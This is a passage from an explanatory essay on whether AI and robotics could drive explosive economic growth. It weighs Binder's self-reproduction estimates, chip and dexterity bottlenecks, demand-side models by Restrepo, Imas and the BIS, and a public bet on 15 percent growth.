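Reinvesting more than about 70 percent hardly helps, because the economy cannot expand its machine factories any faster. Scrapping buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since most of them are in use or are houses. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI study of humanoid robot parts, which found that the world could plausibly be making 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. The study put the doubling time for established kinds of robot at 10 to 16 months.

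The planner has full knowledge and can direct every industry, like the planner in GATE. It also starts with working robots and methods for using them in every job. These assumptions are generous for the first few years, when companies would still be learning how to build automated factories and deciding whether to trust them.

### Whether machines could do all the work

The calculation depends on full automation. The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests this assumption by listing the tasks that a self-reproducing economy would need. It would not need waiters, lawyers or babysitters, because it makes machines and materials rather than consumer services. Slightly more than half of the remaining work would be unnecessary without human workers or could be done remotely. Another 6 percent is operating vehicles and machines, 8 percent is inspecting and measuring things, and the final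 third is work that requires hands.

About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can design the building and the product around the machines. Another 32 percent is outdoors, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers especially difficult because every breakdown is different. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble boxes, but no machine can lay out a car's wiring from start to finish. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity, and that today's methods ignore the sense of touch that human skill depends on.

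Binder replies that people with two-pronged hooks for hands have learned to farm and weld, so an intelligent machine could manage with crude grippers. He also points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades. This is good evidence that the hardware can do many of the tasks, but not that it can do them quickly. Slowness alone would not change the result much, because a robot that takes ten times as long is like one that costs ten times as much, and a tenfold increase in both robot and computing costs only raises the doubling time from 11 to 18 months.

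Tasks that robots cannot do at all matter more. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone displaced from the other tasks could move to that one. By his figures, maintenance and repair by hand make up about 6 percent of the work, which would allow roughly 17-fold growth, or four doublings. But that requires former accountants and shop assistants to become industrial mechanics. If only today's mechanics could do the work, growth would run short of workers almost immediately. Binder did not examine construction tasks one by one, and he expects robots to manage them mainly because the work is coarse and the pieces are large.

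The premise about AI is further from being true than the premise about hardware. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to doing everything a remote worker can do, and that attempts to automate his own job had failed.

### When one part is scarce

Input-output tables average across different products. In the 71-industry version, machinery is a single product, so a factory that makes excavators counts as capacity for making chip equipment. But the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print their circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each costs about $300 million, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.

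An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the US describes these limits in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. A leading factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Silicon wafers go through thousands of steps over several months, and a small change in one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to make real wafers, examine the failures and try again. AI could analyse each batch much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next batch to be made.

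The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, together with capable robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14 percent a year to between 17 and 18 percent over the next two to three years. Capacity would then double about every four years instead of every five. Robots would add little because chip factories are already automated apart from maintenance and repair. The engineer bases the estimate on experience and calls it a guess.

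Both results can be right because they cover different periods. The Samsung engineer asks how quickly today's factories and suppliers could expand. Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow once it had enough of every kind of factory, including those that make lenses and mirrors for ASML. A scarce part delays growth while its suppliers expand, but it lowers the long-run rate only if its own supply chain can never grow quickly or if the part always takes a long time to make.

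How much the delay matters depends on how many chips a machine worker needs. Binder's central estimate is that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 1.3 million servers, costing about $540 billion, could do the thinking of the entire US labour force of 165 million. But the brain estimates he cites span a factor of 10,000. Near the top of that range, the same workforce would need about $54 trillion of servers, and chips would hold the economy back for years. Binder tests a tenfold increase in costs, but not the hundredfold increase this implies. Better software could reduce the number of servers needed, although his calculation holds technology fixed.

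### How supply is responding to the AI boom

AI data centre construction gives some evidence of what happens when demand rises much faster than supply. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were on course to make $725 billion of capital investments in 2026, up 77 percent from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Physical capacity is growing far more slowly. In November the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use by 2030, a rise of about 15 percent a year, as Asianet Newsable (2026) reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

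The agency blamed delays in connecting to power grids and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit). IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* likewise finds that bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely despite booming investment, but that investment in relieving them could allow higher growth after 2030.

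Some of the extra supply would otherwise have gone to other customers. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the world's memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). IDC expects phone prices to rise by about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14 percent. Binder expects the same pattern in an industrial explosion. At first, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and the prices of physical goods would rise.

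These figures do not measure the self-reproduction rate, because people still build the factories and power lines. Electricity use also understates the growth of computing, since newer chips do more computation per kilowatt-hour. But the boom shows that money alone cannot quickly expand a long supply chain. Robots could relieve a shortage of electricians or transformers, but they would not speed up permitting.

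### A ceiling and a forecast

The self-reproduction rate is the fastest an economy could grow with a given set of methods. An economy that consumes some of its output, waits for permits or builds the wrong factories will grow more slowly. Better methods would raise the limit, which is why Binder calls his first estimate conservative. The estimate is therefore not a forecast of actual growth.

Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder for the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). A note on a forum repost of the episode says that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That depends on whether AI and robots can do all the work, and on what their owners and governments choose to do. Binder argues that competition would settle that choice, because if one country banned the robots, another would allow them and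 soon have a much larger industrial base. With a self-reproduction rate of 80 percent a year, after two years a country that reinvested everything would produce twice as much as one that reinvested half. This is a strong incentive to allow the robots, but the same incentive exists today for building power lines and houses, and many places still restrict both.

Binder's calculation refutes the claim that metal shortages or factory construction times would by themselves keep a fully automated economy growing at only a few percent a year. But economists who predict slow growth may expect full automation to happen late, or to reach some industries decades before others, so he goes too far when he writes that they are implicitly predicting it will not happen.

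His results also measure physical output, and he does not try to convert them into GDP because prices would change so drastically. An economy could double its steel and machinery every year without doubling the value of what people consume.

Even at the ceiling, an economy whose methods stay fixed grows at a constant rate, so there is no singularity. If research shortened the doubling time from a year to a few months and then to weeks, growth would be explosive for as long as the improvements lasted. But growth that fast could not continue for long on Earth, because energy is limited. By Binder's figures, solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. People now use 18 terawatts, so energy use would reach that limit after a little more than eight doublings.

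## Limits from scarce goods and missing buyers

Binder calculates how fast machines could make more machines, but not whether anyone would want what they make. Even if machines can do nearly all work, growth can slow because people want things that machines cannot supply, or because those who want the output lack the income to buy it. These two limits partly offset each other, since work that only people can do also gives them money to spend.

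### Work that growth needs and work it can do without

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the long run after AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, given enough compute. In his model, the amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the hours people spend on it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute that replaces one hour of human work. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 10¹⁸ operations, then 5 × 10¹⁸ operations do as much as a bookkeeper does in five hours.

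Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of the task or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. All other work is supplementary. If an economy grew a million times larger while the number of power stations and poetry readings stayed the same, buyers would probably offer more and more for another power station, which would make power stations a bottleneck. If the price of another poetry reading levelled off, poetry readings would be supplementary, even if people enjoyed them very much.

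As compute expands, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, because the value of the work rises until it exceeds the cost of the compute. Some supplementary work may stay with people forever, because the compute would earn more elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo suggests that growth could continue without many of today's jobs, in which case people might never bother to automate them.

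The same reasoning determines wages. A firm will not pay an engineer more than it would cost to have compute do the same work, and that cost depends on what the compute could earn in other uses. With one kind of worker, long-run output is

Y = p·(Q + α·L),

where Q and L are now totals for the whole economy and p is what one more unit of compute adds to output. The wage is p·α, and labour's share of income is αL/(Q + αL). Once the economy has nine times the compute needed to replace everyone, workers receive 10 percent of income. At 999 times, they receive 0.1 percent.

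Labour's share of income can fall towards zero without wages falling. In the equation, the wage stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows. Total wages also cannot fall below what people could produce without AI, because people could still work for and buy from one another. But this holds only because people in the model need nothing except their own labour to produce things. If data centres outbid farms for land and power, people could become poorer.

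In this long run, output grows at the same rate as compute, so growth accelerates only if the growth of compute does. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe this result as growth decoupled from human labour. The result depends on the assumption that some finite amount of compute can replace people in every bottleneck.

### Physical work at a higher price

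Marc Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions that assumption, since work that people find easy, such as handling objects, can be very hard for machines. He supposes that people must always do at least one essential physical task. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between physical and cognitive work, labour then keeps a permanent share of income, β, and output grows at

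(1 − β)·(growth of compute) + β·(growth of labour and its productivity).

In Bara's example, β is one half and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Output then grows by about 10.5 percent a year, even if labour and its productivity never grow. A permanent human bottleneck therefore roughly halves growth without stopping it. If σ were below 1, income would shift towards physical workers, and output would eventually stop growing unless physical work grew too.

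Bara also considers a case where AI can do physical work but needs ten million times as much compute for it as for cognitive work. In his example, AI can take over all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92. These dates are unreliable because he sets the world's AI capacity at 10²² operations a year, although the estimate he cites appears to be a rate per second. Correcting this cuts the time for physical work from 92 years to about six, but his example has only about 500,000 workers. For a US-sized labour force of 165 million, the corrected figure is about 35 years, or ten if compute doubles every year.

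The need for extra compute could therefore delay the automation of physical work by decades without preventing it. The calculation leaves out robot bodies, whose cost and limited dexterity could cause a longer delay.

### Services that people value because a person provides them

Some work might stay human even if machines could do it perfectly. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. For example, many people will pay more to watch a musician play than to hear a flawless recording. Imas compares this shift to the one that moved 40 percent of American workers from farms into factories and offices.

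The comparison with the move from farms to factories works better for jobs than for growth. Factories absorbed farm workers and then used machines to make each of them more productive. Relational services cannot use machines to the same extent, because replacing the person removes part of what the customer wanted. If such services take half of all spending and their output cannot grow, everything else must grow by 20 percent a year for the whole economy to grow by 10 percent. If they take 90 percent, everything else must double every year.

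Imas made the same case in an interview with Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Trammell's earlier work with Korinek gives reasons for doubt, since it leaves open what such labor will cost. A market can survive without being large. In their example, people still spend money on horses, but horses are now a very small part of the transport business.

In Restrepo's terms, relational services are a bottleneck only if the price people will pay for them keeps rising as the economy grows. Nordhaus found that spending has moved slightly away from products that became cheaper, but existing data are a limited guide because people have never had to choose between a human service and an equally good machine version across most of the economy.

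If Imas is right, many people will keep earning wages and will be able to buy what the machines make. That weakens the argument that automation will leave firms without customers.

### Who buys the output

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where everyone eats fish and coconuts. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to picking coconuts and can afford more of both foods. When machines take over coconut picking too, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

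His formal model makes output depend on spending:

Y = B / (1 − m),

where B is consumption that does not depend on current income and m is the fraction of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. With 60 percent of income going to workers, m is 0.62, and a B of 38 gives output of 100. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, m falls to 0.235. Lower prices raise B to 40, but output still falls to 52.

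The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. If B rose to 57, output would fall only if the workers' share dropped below 33 percent. If B rose above 80, output could not fall even if workers earned nothing. Imas points out that people have repeatedly found new things to want, such as air conditioning and international travel, and that AI could add life extension or virtual worlds.

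The simple version also leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, keeping output at 100 requires investment to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. Normally, interest rates would fall until firms wanted to invest that much. If rates reach a floor first, output falls to about 37.

This trap is hard to combine with full automation. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, firms should have far more profitable uses for investment than they do today. In Binder's calculations, an economy that reinvests half its output can double in a little over four years. Such models predict a high return on capital and rising interest rates, whereas Imas's trap requires rates to be stuck at their floor. Imas thinks weak demand could slow growth but is unlikely to make it negative.

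He also describes a slower route to decline, which Seth Benzell and colleagues modelled. Automation makes today's owners of capital richer but lowers wages, so later generations save less. The capital stock then shrinks, and those generations end up poorer despite better technology.

### The BIS model of a demand bottleneck

Firms may also stop innovating even though the economy is investing heavily. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, an October 2026 working paper, that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and could leave AI innovators with a shrinking consumer market.

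BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes a model with workers, who spend most of their income, and owners of capital, who spend less of theirs. A firm pays to automate another task only if it expects the future profits to cover the cost. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who invest more of it in AI. Firms foresee a smaller market for consumer products, so they stop automating new tasks.

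| Scenario | Output growth | Labour share | Natural interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% | Little or no fall | Stays at its level before AI |
| Bounded productivity boost | Rises by a constant amount | Little or no fall | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps rising | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but by less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its level before AI |

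The natural interest rate is the rate that keeps spending in line with what the economy can produce. It rises at first in the demand-bottleneck scenario too, so a rise in interest rates could not show whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or a stall. The growth chart runs to 2060 and its scale ends at 5 percent, so growth appears to stay well below double digits until then, even in the transformative scenario.

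BIS produces the four scenarios by changing how much work AI can automate and how much innovation depends on consumer demand. The outcome also depends on how quickly competition reduces AI firms' profit margins and how soon their products and equipment become obsolete. BIS matches the model's starting point to data on productivity, profit margins and the labour share, but says the numbers that most affect the outcome are uncertain.

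The consumer market can grow even as consumption's share of output falls. Suppose consumers buy 80 percent of an output of 100, and automation cuts their share to 35 percent. If output doubles, consumer spending falls from 80 to 70. If output triples, it rises to 105. Innovation becomes less profitable only if consumption's share falls faster than output rises, or if innovation gets more expensive as the economy grows.

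Firms can also sell to other firms. Most of the output in Binder's fastest-growing economy is machines, materials and buildings for further production, and its chip makers could profit from better chips without selling any to consumers. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek describes a human economy and an AI economy developing in parallel. AI agents could also buy things for their own purposes if the law let them own assets.

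GDP counts investment as well as consumption, so a very unequal economy could keep growing while the owners of capital built ever more machines. They might want to become richer later, gain power over rivals or build things that aren't sold today. But if they lost interest in growth, or if innovation depended on consumers, fast growth would stop. Demand for machines makes a collapse less likely, but it doesn't help people who have lost their wages.

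Governments can also replace lost demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that automation can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, and that looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. In the short run, however, AI makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Monetary policy also cannot restore demand in Imas's trap, because interest rates there cannot fall far enough. Imas suggests a fund that gives everyone a stake in the growing income from capital, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with oil revenue. This would keep up consumer spending without taxing AI companies.

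### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In their September 2026 essay, Moll and Imas combine these objections with earlier ones about automation and research. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth. Their claim is that growth above 10 percent within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
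2. People continue to spend heavily on what AI automates.
3. Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, which makes technology grow explosively.

The first is partly necessary. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent although people use AI for only 30 percent of work. Epoch AI found that growth in GATE can pass 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a threshold of 13 percent for explosive growth, but its model sets σ to 1 and the remaining human tasks cannot cap output.

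Speed matters more than coverage. The extreme scenario raises GDP by 32 percent within a few years. Spread over 15 years, the same gain would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth.

The second assumption covers the effects of messy jobs, relational services and scarce physical inputs. Moll and Imas state it too strictly when they require AI to have fully automated every product that people want. If automated products make up a third of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, the whole economy grows by 10 percent even if nothing else grows.

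But that pace is hard to sustain. With σ at 0.5, the automated products' share of spending would fall from 33 to 12 percent within five years, after which they would add less than 4 percentage points to growth. Double-digit growth can therefore begin while people still do many jobs, but it can last only if automation keeps spreading or the remaining work also becomes more productive.

The third assumption has to hold in some form, since firms will not keep producing things that nobody buys, but the buyers don't have to be workers or consumers. The second half of the assumption is more demanding, because investors have to commit money before the growth arrives. GATE's planner invests that early because it is assumed to know that automation will succeed, which real investors can only guess.

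The fourth is stronger than necessary. An economy growing by 15 percent a year could lose 4 percent of its output to an attack and still end the year 10 percent larger. Attacks would have to be very damaging or frequent to prevent fast growth, though by Jones's argument about weak links, one attack on an essential service could do that much damage.

The fifth is unnecessary for double-digit growth, although a singularity usually requires it or some other source of increasing returns. The economy in Binder's model grows by roughly 19 to 26 percent a year with today's methods, solar power and half its output reinvested. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario also has only slightly faster research. Faster research would matter most if automation stalled before reaching physical work, because better technology would then have to make up for the shortage of workers.

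The list is therefore too strict for a single year of 10 percent growth. It is more convincing for a decade or more of such growth, which would require automation to keep spreading to new work while investment and demand kept pace with it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory, so the disagreement is about how likely it is and how soon it could happen.

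Moll and Imas suggest that people who work in AI may extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, reason from self-interest, or find the mathematics of growth models too attractive. Any of these could explain an overconfident forecast, but they aren't evidence about how fast the economy will grow.

Their own baseline of 4 to 5 percent is at least twice the current US growth rate, so it is not conservative. They say the uncertainty is enormous and do not call the baseline a forecast.

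### The bet on 15 percent growth

Detailed argument has so far done little to reduce disagreement about how likely explosive growth is. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. After they exchanged arguments, the median forecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up, 22 participants each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's case, and their forecasts still did not converge.

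In August 2026, Moll and four others agreed to bet on a similar question for the US. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real GDP per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win.

The side betting on fast growth has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. That figure is only a rough guide to what the bettors believe, because an extra $40,000, even adjusted for inflation, might matter less to someone living in an economy that had just grown by 15 percent. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.

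Output is compared with its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count as explosive growth. Under the terms, only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

Even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP per person would grow by 14.8 percent, just short of the bet's threshold, if the population grew by half a percent that year. The bet also ends several years before the 10-to-15-year period in Moll and Imas's essay. Growth of 12 percent in 2032 would not win MacAskill the bet, but it would be strong evidence against Moll and Imas's view that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely.
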